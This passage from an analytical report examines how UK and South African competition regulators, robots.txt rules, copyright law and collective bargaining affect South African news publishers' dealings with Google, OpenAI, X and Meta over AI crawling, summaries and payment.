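The last row of the table exists largely because of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which gave it the power to impose rules on Google's conduct. On 3 June 2026 it used that power to impose the *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which obliges Google to let publishers withhold pages collected for Search from its generative AI, without ranking those pages lower in ordinary results.

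The order covers both training and grounding. Google must also show publishers how often their pages appear in AI features and how often people click on them, and take reasonable steps to credit its sources clearly. Google can't get around a publisher's refusal by paying another company to crawl the site, although it may still use open-source datasets that contain the articles. Most of the order took effect six months after publication, but Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withdraw individual pages.

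Google had opposed page-level controls, arguing that they would require constant recrawling and confuse users, but the CMA saw no evidence that they would need more crawling. Many publishers wanted Google to go further and use separate crawlers for Search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler as they block GPTBot. The CMA judged that better controls would be about as effective as separate crawlers and more proportionate, so it chose the controls. Publishers got less of what they asked for on data, since Google will not have to supply separate figures for each AI feature.

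Some publishers told the CMA that they would not dare to opt out, because AI Overviews occupy the most prominent place on the page. The CMA still expects the right to refuse to improve their bargaining position with Google, and has said it will consider further measures if it doesn't. The number of publishers that opt out will be a good early test of that expectation.

The CMA's order covers publishers in every country, but only where Google shows their work to users in the UK. A Durban paper therefore has the same right as The Guardian to withhold its articles when someone searches in London, but the order gives it no such right when someone searches in Durban. The CMA included foreign publishers because it reasoned that if only some publishers could withdraw, their readers might go to rivals that couldn't. It also added a clause to stop Google from retaliating in other countries against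 a paper that withholds its articles.

### What South African publishers can use

South African publishers can also use Google's opt-out, which is in the settings of Search Console, Google's free service for website owners. Google began testing the control with some British sites on the day of the CMA's decision and extended it to all websites worldwide on 31 August 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). Google could later withdraw the control in South Africa without breaching the British order.

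The control applies to AI Overviews, to AI Mode (a version of Search that works like a chatbot) and to AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Sites are included by default, and excluding one generally takes a few days. Google says in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it won't use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search, but that excluded sites will get no traffic from the AI features.

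Before blocking, a publisher would want to know how much traffic it gets from Google's AI features. Google's new reports show how often a site's pages appear in those features, but they did not include clicks when Google released them worldwide, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026). Google says the reports may not appear for sites with too few AI impressions, which could exclude the smallest papers.

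Google had until 3 December 2026 to report clicks from AI Overviews in Britain, and the requirement covered only UK users (Dobler, 2026, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*). A month before the deadline, Google had no news about adding this data (Southern, 2026, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*). Even if Google complied fully, a Limpopo newspaper would learn little from the UK figures about its readers in South Africa.

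News sites that opt out of Google's AI search features may also lose their Top Stories links on some searches. Top Stories is a row of news links that Google often shows in its results and sometimes places inside the AI Overview. Shehata, an analyst whose company NewzDash tracks publishers' search visibility, found that the embedded row and the usual one did not appear together. He thinks opting out will probably remove a publisher from the embedded row, leaving it with no Top Stories link on those searches. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* points out that Google hasn't confirmed this and that NewzDash published no sample sizes.

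The benefit of opting out depends on whether other publishers have the same story. If a national site withdraws its report on the budget, Google can write the same AI Overview from a dozen others, and the site only loses its link. A local paper in Limpopo, however, may be the only one to have sent a reporter to a burst water main. Without its article, Google has much less to summarise, and a resident who wants to know when the water will be back has more reason to click. Opting out could therefore help a local paper more than a large one, provided that nobody else has rewritten its story.

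A cautious publisher can try this on part of its site, because Search Console lets an owner register a section, such as everything under /sport/, and set the control for that section alone. A newspaper could exclude its sports pages for two months and compare their search visits with those of its other pages, which would give it some evidence of how exclusion affects its own traffic. Matches and holidays also affect visits, so a result from only two weeks would mean little.

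### How much traffic news sites have lost

Leading South African news sites lost an average of about a fifth of their daily page views between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Protocol Gap report figures cited in Davis. Internationally, traffic fell at 42 of the 50 largest English-language news sites over the same period, with a median fall of 17%. Michael Markovitz said at the report's launch that traffic had "pretty much fallen off a cliff" as AI summaries became more prominent.

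The report doesn't establish that AI caused the losses. The timing is consistent with that explanation, and so is the similarity between South Africa and the rest of the world, which suggests that most of the decline did not have a purely local cause. But social networks and changes in how people follow the news also affect many countries. Page views would also fall if the same number of people visited but each opened fewer articles.

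Differences in the news between the two Mays affect the comparison. In May 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa met Donald Trump at the White House, a huge story in South Africa, and a busy starting month makes the later fall look steeper. The South African figure is also an average, so unlike the international median, it could be dragged down by a collapse in traffic at one or two publishers.

New blocking is an unlikely cause, because the audit's blocking rate barely changed between December 2025 and May 2026.

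Stronger evidence that AI Overviews take readers away comes from Wikipedia. Google introduced the summaries at different times in different places, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used this staggered rollout and Wikipedia's language editions to estimate the summaries' effect. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) reports that they found a decline in search traffic to English Wikipedia. News sites may lose less traffic, because a summary can replace an encyclopedia entry more completely than it can replace a news report.

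In the December 2025 version of their paper, Zhao and Berman found no sudden drop in news sites' traffic when ChatGPT or AI Overviews appeared. Traffic fell in August 2024, and over the next six months it was 13% lower, relative to the top 100 retail sites, than in the six months before. A more conventional calculation gave 8%. The later months include the Christmas shopping season, when retailers' traffic rises, so some of the relative decline may reflect higher retail traffic rather than lower news traffic.

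### How many readers chatbots send

Chatbots replaced little of the lost traffic. The Competition Commission counted just under two million visits from popular AI chatbots to 222 South African news sites between January and May 2025. That averages about 1,800 visits per site per month, or 60 a day.

Davis also compares the referrals with the 256 million visits that people made to chatbots in the same period, which gives roughly one click to a South African news site for every 130 chatbot visits. This ratio doesn't measure how often news readers click through, because most people who open ChatGPT want something other than news, such as a recipe, a translation or help with an email. It also doesn't measure the share of publishers' traffic that comes from chatbots, because calculating that would require each site's total visits.

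Referrals were probably spread unevenly across the 222 sites, because big sites publish more articles and appear in more answers. Few sites can have received close to the average, and some vernacular papers may have received none. In a hypothetical split where the ten biggest sites took 80% of the referrals, they would have averaged about 32,000 a month each, and the other 212 about 380, or 12 or 13 a day.

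The figures are also more than 18 months old. More people may now reach news sites through chatbots, or fewer may click through because chatbots answer their questions more fully. If referrals had grown tenfold, the average site would get 18,000 a month, which would be worth protecting. A count of chatbot referrals would also normally leave out clicks from AI Overviews, since those arrive as visits from Google. Publishers can check their own chatbot referrals without waiting for the Commission to count again, because ordinary analytics software usually records when a reader has come from ChatGPT's site.

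### What a small site would put at risk

Take an imaginary town paper with 50,000 visits a month, of which 30,000 come from Google Search and 400 from chatbots.

| What the paper refuses | What it could lose each month |
|---|---|
| GPTBot, ClaudeBot and other training crawlers | Probably nothing; 3,500 visits if the 7% loss at large sites applied |
| Google-Extended | Any of the 400 visits that come from the Gemini apps |
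| OAI-SearchBot and other retrieval crawlers | Much of the 400 |
| ChatGPT-User and other fetchers | Some of the 400, if the fetcher obeys |
| Google's AI search features, through Search Console | An unknown part of the 30,000 |
| Googlebot | Most of the 30,000, as pages drop out of Search or go out of date |

The newspaper can block training crawlers at little risk, and can also disallow Google-Extended unless it values its links in Gemini. If it blocks retrieval crawlers, it would lose at most a few hundred visits, though some of these may come from people who have never heard of the newspaper. Blocking Googlebot would put 60% of its readership at risk.

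The effect of Google's new control is the hardest to judge, because the paper can't see how many of its 30,000 search visits start in an AI Overview. If 5% do, opting out puts 1,500 visits at risk, almost four times as many as it gets from all chatbots combined. It might regain some of them if readers who no longer find their answer in the summary click through to the site. Trying the control on a single section first would limit the loss if they don't.

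## The competition inquiry, copyright and payment

South Africa's Competition Commission has secured AI opt-outs for publishers and R688 million (about $40 million) in support from Google, but it has not secured a scheme that makes AI companies pay for journalism. A newspaper that wants OpenAI to pay for its articles still has to negotiate or sue, and a small one would struggle to do either.

### How the inquiry gathered its evidence

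The Commission opened its Media and Digital Platforms Market Inquiry, which covered search, social media, generative AI and digital advertising, on 17 October 2023. In a market inquiry, the Commission looks for features of a whole market that harm competition, and it does not have to accuse any one company of breaking the law.

The inquiry's panel began with requests for information and a survey of business users, according to the Competition Commission's *Publication of the Final Report and Decision* (2025), a notice in the Government Gazette. It held public hearings in March 2024 and closed hearings between June and August, followed by a consumer survey and focus groups in October. After releasing its provisional report on 24 February 2025, the panel took written comments, asked more questions, and spent August to October discussing its final findings and remedies with those involved. It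 sent five rounds of information requests in all, according to Bizcommunity's *MDPMI report released; Google commits R688m to SA media*.

These powers gave the panel evidence that nobody can get from robots.txt files, including how many readers chatbots send to news sites. But on some questions it had to rely on what the technology companies chose to tell it.

### What it found about AI companies

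The inquiry found that AI companies had scraped news articles without paying for them and used them both to train models and to answer questions. It thought South African journalism was probably "a very small fraction of the total training dataset", in a passage quoted in Bird's *Five key takeaways from the Competition Commission report into Big Tech*. The panel said this was based on the information it had at the time, and AI companies rarely disclose everything they train on.

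If the fraction is that small, publishers are in a weak bargaining position when they ask for payment for training, because a developer could leave out their articles with almost no effect on the model. Their position is stronger when they ask for payment for articles used in chatbot answers, because answering a question about a by-election in Makhanda requires a South African source, however little South African text the model was trained on.

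In its provisional report, the panel identified ChatGPT, Meta AI, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as the chatbots likely to have the largest combined effect on news media. The Citizen reported that the panel based this on how the chatbots are distributed. Meta AI reaches people through social media, Gemini through Android devices and Copilot through desktop computers.

AI companies had little interest in licensing South African news and were instead signing deals with a few large global media groups. The panel thought the small size of South African publishers was one of the obstacles. In its final report, it repeated that small outlets often lack the skill to opt out.

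### From the provisional report to the final one

The provisional report was much tougher on technology companies than the final one. According to the Press Council, it raised the possibility of a levy of 5% to 10% on search, social media and AI companies if they could not reach an agreement with publishers. The final report does not mention the levy. Markovitz, in *Media and Digital Platforms Inquiry final report*, links the omission to American threats of retaliation against countries that tax digital companies, and to the requirements of South Africa's treasury and legislative process.

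The panel had also wanted Google to pay between R300 million and R500 million. Press accounts differ on whether this was a yearly sum or a total, which determines whether the final R688 million is a retreat. Engineering News' *Provisional inquiry report outlines measures to reshape South Africa’s digital platforms market* describes it as yearly, for three to five years. That comes to between R900 million and R2.5 billion, so Google settled for between about a quarter and three-quarters of the original demand. The Press Council's summary gives it as the total over those years, in which case Google agreed to pay more than the panel had asked for. The yearly figure fits better with Markovitz's account of a regulator that scaled back its ambitions.

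Two other proposals changed in ways that matter to small publishers. The panel had provisionally found that Meta and X should stop pushing down posts that link to news articles, but it did not require this in the end. It had also proposed changing Google's search algorithms to favour South African news. Google will instead give users tools to prioritise local sources and help publishers improve their websites.

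### What the AI remedies require

| Who | What they have to do | Timing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies, including OpenAI | Offer South African publishers the same content controls and opt-outs as in the EU, and train publishers twice a year | From the final report's release | Binding |
| X.AI, maker of the Grok chatbot | Train publishers twice a year on Grok's settings and robots.txt | For two years | Voluntary since November 2026 |
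| X | Explain in its workshops how publishers can manage the use of their content on X, including for training Grok | Twice a year for two years | Binding, as amended in November 2026 |
| Google | Pay into an AI Innovation Fund for mainstream media | For three years | Binding |
| Minister of Trade, Industry and Competition | Allow publishers to bargain collectively, including over AI licensing | Left to the minister | Recommendation |

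Most of the big platforms agreed to their remedies before the report appeared. The journalist Siyanda Mthethwa named OpenAI among the companies that would offer the controls and the training.

Markovitz explains that companies subject to the binding remedies must swear an affidavit every year that they have complied, and give 20 working or calendar days' written notice before they change or drop a remedy. The Commission can take a company that persistently fails to comply to the Competition Tribunal, which can issue orders and penalties. The Commission had to meet a lower legal test than in an ordinary competition case. Burger-Smidt points out in *South Africa’s Digital Markets regime has arrived* that it needed to find only an "adverse effect on competition", not a substantial lessening of it.

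It is less clear how much the opt-outs add, because South African newspapers could disallow GPTBot or Google-Extended long before November 2025. The remedy mainly stops AI companies from offering better controls to EU publishers than to South African ones. It also uses the EU as the benchmark, although the strongest recent rule on AI summaries came from Britain's CMA.

The training could help more, but the publishers who need it most may not qualify. According to Markovitz, publishers must belong to the Press Council or the Broadcasting Complaints Commission of South Africa to receive several of the benefits, including some training and AI protections. This rule keeps out sites that merely pose as news outlets, but it may also exclude a two-person community paper that has never joined either body.

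### Where Google's R688 million goes

Markovitz gives this breakdown of the package. The totals in the third column are calculated from the yearly sums.

| Part of the package | Payments | Total | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News Showcase | R71 million a year for five years | R355 million | National publishers and broadcasters |
| Digital News Transformation Fund | R38 million a year for three years, then R19 million a year for two | R152 million | Small and community media |
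| AI Innovation Fund | R45 million a year for three years | R135 million | Mainstream media |
| Training | R11.6 million over three years | R11.6 million | The whole industry |

These parts add up to R653.6 million, about R34 million less than the headline figure. Google had promised the first R114 million of the transformation fund a year earlier, so at most R574 million of the package is new.

More than half of the money goes to News Showcase, in which Google pays publishers to present selected articles in its news products, a form of licensing for display. The AI Innovation Fund appears to pay for newsrooms to use AI themselves. The breakdown includes no payment to publishers for the use of their articles to train Gemini or for AI Overviews that summarise them, and Markovitz confirms that the inquiry did not set up a system to pay publishers for training data.

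Small publishers get less than a quarter of the listed money through the transformation fund, plus a share of the training. If Google spread the R11.6 million for training equally over the 263 sites in the audit, each would get training worth roughly R15,000 a year, and only part of that training would concern crawlers.

### What had happened by late 2026

X did not take part in the negotiations, but the panel imposed remedies on X and X.AI, and both appealed to the Competition Tribunal. On 18 November 2026, a year after the final report, the Commission announced a settlement. According to *X talks its way out of tougher CompCom remedies* (Mawson, 2026), the companies withdrew their appeals, X's support for publishers was shortened from three years to two, and X.AI's obligation became a voluntary undertaking.

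X has six months from the date the amended remedies take effect to launch its programme. A publisher must attend at least one workshop, apply, and meet X's rules before it can use the company's tools for earning money. The four South African publishers that the Commission identified in X's revenue-sharing scheme had earned a total of $914.25. X disputed that the figures covered every publisher and journalist enrolled.

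Arthur Goldstuck, who heads the research company World Wide Worx, told Mawson that X had managed to "run rings" around the Commission. According to The Herald's *Competition Commission defends X media deal* (2026), the Commission argues that an agreed framework gives newsrooms practical help and a realistic basis for collective bargaining. Goldstuck's criticism is convincing on money, since the deal guarantees publishers no income. The X.AI part could still be useful if it happens, because it covers robots.txt directly. X may record its own workshops and translate them into up to five local languages where there is enough demand.

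Much less is public about the other companies. OpenAI and the rest should have held two rounds of training by November 2026, and the first annual affidavits should be due. If the Commission published the affidavits, publishers could see who had received training and what Google had paid. The audit can't settle the matter, because its second count came only six months after the final report, when some of the training may not have started.

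### Judging the settlement

Markovitz calls the final report "a pragmatic settlement with unfinished business". He argues that if the Commission had tried to force a redesign of the market, South Africa would have faced years of litigation, with no support reaching newsrooms in the meantime. His think tank lobbied the inquiry through an alliance led by the South African National Editors' Forum (Sanef), so he is partly assessing his own side's results. He nonetheless lists many things that are missing, including a licensing framework for AI and secure funding for the Press Council.

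X's case partly supports him. X contested its remedies, and publishers waited a year for its workshops. But X also received lighter duties, which gives other companies a reason to contest theirs next time.

Daily Maverick's *Competition Commission report on Big Tech and media offers scant hope* is harsher, describing the industry as "gasping for breath" and the package as little more than a pat on the back. William Bird, who runs the advocacy group Media Monitoring Africa, expects many people to find the amounts too small given the cost of producing credible news.

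Google responded to the provisional report with a long submission and a short accompanying note, *Our response to the Provisional Report on the MDPM Inquiry* (2025). In the note, it promised to work towards "balanced outcomes" and invest in tools that help publishers adapt. The final package fits that position well, because Google pays for programmes and products and the money is not described as compensation for articles it has used.

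Martin van Staden of the Free Market Foundation, a South African think tank, argues that platforms help South African media and disputes that publishers are owed anything. Some of the inquiry's evidence fits his argument. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok carry news to community and vernacular audiences that a small outlet would struggle to reach alone, and publishers choose to post there. His argument is strongest for search links and Facebook posts that bring readers to a publisher's site. It is weaker for chatbots, which can use an article without sending anyone to it, and the inquiry counted few visits from them.

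### What a robots.txt refusal is worth in court

A Disallow line in a site's robots.txt file can prove that the publisher refused a particular crawler on a particular date, if someone has kept a copy of the file. Davis reports that publishers have cited such rules in complaints in three countries. Judges have so far treated the rules as evidence of what a publisher wanted, but have been reluctant to treat them as a technical barrier to access.

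The clearest American ruling came in December 2025. Ziff Davis, the publisher of PCMag, argued that OpenAI broke the US law against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works by ignoring its robots.txt files. Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed that claim, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. He did not decide whether copying the articles infringed copyright, so a publisher can still use its robots.txt file as evidence that OpenAI had no permission.

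A refusal can have more legal effect in the European Union, where copyright law generally lets companies copy lawfully accessible text for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right to refuse. For online content, the reservation should be machine-readable. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against a group of Dutch publishers that had sued HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service. The publishers' robots.txt files refused GPTBot and several other AI crawlers by name, but not HowardsHome's, and the court did not accept the files as a reservation against everyone. A South African robots.txt file that names three crawlers could likewise fail as a reservation against any other crawler.

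A publisher that does not block a crawler may also be treated as having permitted it. In 2006 a federal court in Nevada found that a writer, Blake Field, had given Google implied permission to show stored copies of his web pages, because he knew how to refuse with a tag and chose not to. By that reasoning, an editor who deliberately leaves a site open to GPTBot would find it harder to object later than one who had never heard of the crawler.

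None of these rulings binds a South African court. South African law accepts electronic records as evidence, and their weight depends partly on how reliably they were stored. A newspaper could therefore strengthen its position at almost no cost by saving a dated copy of its robots.txt file after every change, along with the server logs that show which crawlers came back.

### South African copyright law

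The Copyright Act of 1978 has no exception for AI training. Copying a substantial part of an article generally requires the owner's permission, even if the owner hasn't opted out. The Act allows "fair dealing" for certain purposes, such as research or private study, criticism, and reporting current events. A company that copied a newspaper's archive to build a commercial chatbot would have trouble showing that its copying qualified, although South African courts do not appear to have ruled on this.

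The inquiry's remedies give publishers better ways to opt out, which treats copying as acceptable until they object. But a newspaper that never wrote a robots.txt rule may still have a copyright claim. The rule would mainly help it rebut a defence that it had consented to the copying.

Copyright does not cover facts or "news of the day", so a chatbot can report that a mayor has resigned without infringing copyright. Publishers have found it hard to win copyright cases even against each other. Moneyweb, a financial news site, sued Media24 over seven articles that Media24's site Fin24 had reworked, and in 2016 the High Court in Johannesburg found infringement in only one.

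A bigger problem is that the South African Act governs copying in South Africa, and the large AI companies probably do most of their copying and training elsewhere. A Durban publisher might therefore have to pay American legal fees to sue in California or New York, where judges would apply the American doctrine of fair use.

Parliament passed a Copyright Amendment Bill in 2024 that would bring a version of fair use to South Africa. The bill would replace the closed list of permitted purposes with an open one. Courts would weigh factors including the purpose of the copying, the amount copied, and whether the result substitutes for the original in the market. The bill does not mention AI training. A developer could argue that training is a new kind of use and does not compete with any particular article. A publisher would have a stronger case against a chatbot that summarises a new story so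 fully that readers don't need to open it.

President Cyril Ramaphosa doubted whether the bill was constitutional, and in October 2024 he referred it to the Constitutional Court instead of signing it. The 1978 rules apply unless an amendment takes effect. Publishers who hope to rely on copyright have some reason to prefer the 1978 rules, because the closed list gives AI companies fewer defences.

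### Bargaining as a group

The inquiry's findings support Irene Jay Liu's call at the audit's launch for publishers to act as an industry. *CompCom orders social media giants to invest in SA media* (Malinga, 2025) reports that one source of national news can usually replace another, so a publisher that withdraws its articles leaves room for a competitor. If 20 newspapers cover the finance minister's budget speech and only one blocks OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT loses almost nothing, but OpenAI has a reason to negotiate if all 20 block it.

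Under competition law, rival newspapers that agree on a price for their articles risk breaking the ban on price-fixing, and jointly refusing to supply them could carry a similar risk. The inquiry therefore recommended a block exemption, a regulation that permits a whole category of agreements. It would let publishers negotiate together over AI licensing, platforms' payment terms and advertising technology, and let community media sell advertising jointly. The minister, Parks Tau, does not appear to have issued the exemption yet.

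An exemption would allow publishers to bargain but would not oblige OpenAI to negotiate. Markovitz likewise writes that it offers legal cover but leaves the imbalance of power unchanged. The proposed levy had given technology companies a reason to reach an agreement, but the final report dropped it. Without it, publishers would have to apply pressure themselves by blocking crawlers. Fewer than a third of the audited sites block even one AI crawler, so an AI company can currently collect much of the country's news without anyone's agreement.

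Publishers would also have to divide the money. According to the Press Council's summary, Google's payments in earlier schemes abroad favoured mainstream media, and Meta responded to one scheme by blocking news altogether. Suppose 200 South African sites jointly won R20 million a year. An equal split would give each site R100,000, enough to matter to a community paper. If they split it by page views and the ten biggest sites had 80% of the views, those ten would get R1.6 million each and the other 190 about R21,000 each. The big publishers have the articles that AI companies most want, so they could threaten to leave if the group chose the equal split.

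Collective licensing is untested in South Africa, but it is still the most plausible way for a small outlet to earn anything from AI companies, since the inquiry found almost no interest in deals with individual South African publishers. Small publishers that can expect little money from it might benefit more from shared technical help, which doesn't require an exemption from the minister or an AI company willing to pay.

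### Meta's new terms

In November 2026 Sanef warned that Meta could use South African journalism to train AI without paying for it (Patel, 2026, *Sanef warns Meta could use SA news to train AI*). It objected to Meta's latest commercial terms, which apply to businesses that use Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp.

News/Media Alliance's *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes Meta terms, due to take effect on 30 October, that authorise the company to send crawlers to any website associated with a business's products or services. Meta treats continued use of its services as acceptance, so a publisher that objects has to stop using them commercially. After complaints, Meta deleted the word "train" from the list of permitted uses, but kept the right to use the content to "develop, improve, research, and maintain" its advertising and business products. The Alliance, which represents more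 than 2,000 American publishers, interprets the terms in the way most alarming to its members. But the remaining wording is broad enough for Meta to argue that it covers some kinds of AI development.

These terms could undermine a refusal in robots.txt. If a community paper disallows Meta-ExternalAgent but also runs a business page on Facebook, Meta could argue that the paper accepted a contract permitting the crawling. A court would have to decide whether the contract or the robots.txt file takes precedence, and the contract is the more formal document.

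Small outlets are the least able to object, because many of them reach their readers mainly through social media. The competition remedies may draw more of them onto Meta's platforms. Meta has agreed to give South African publishers advertising credits and quarterly training in how to build a stronger presence there, and publishers will probably need a business account to use either.
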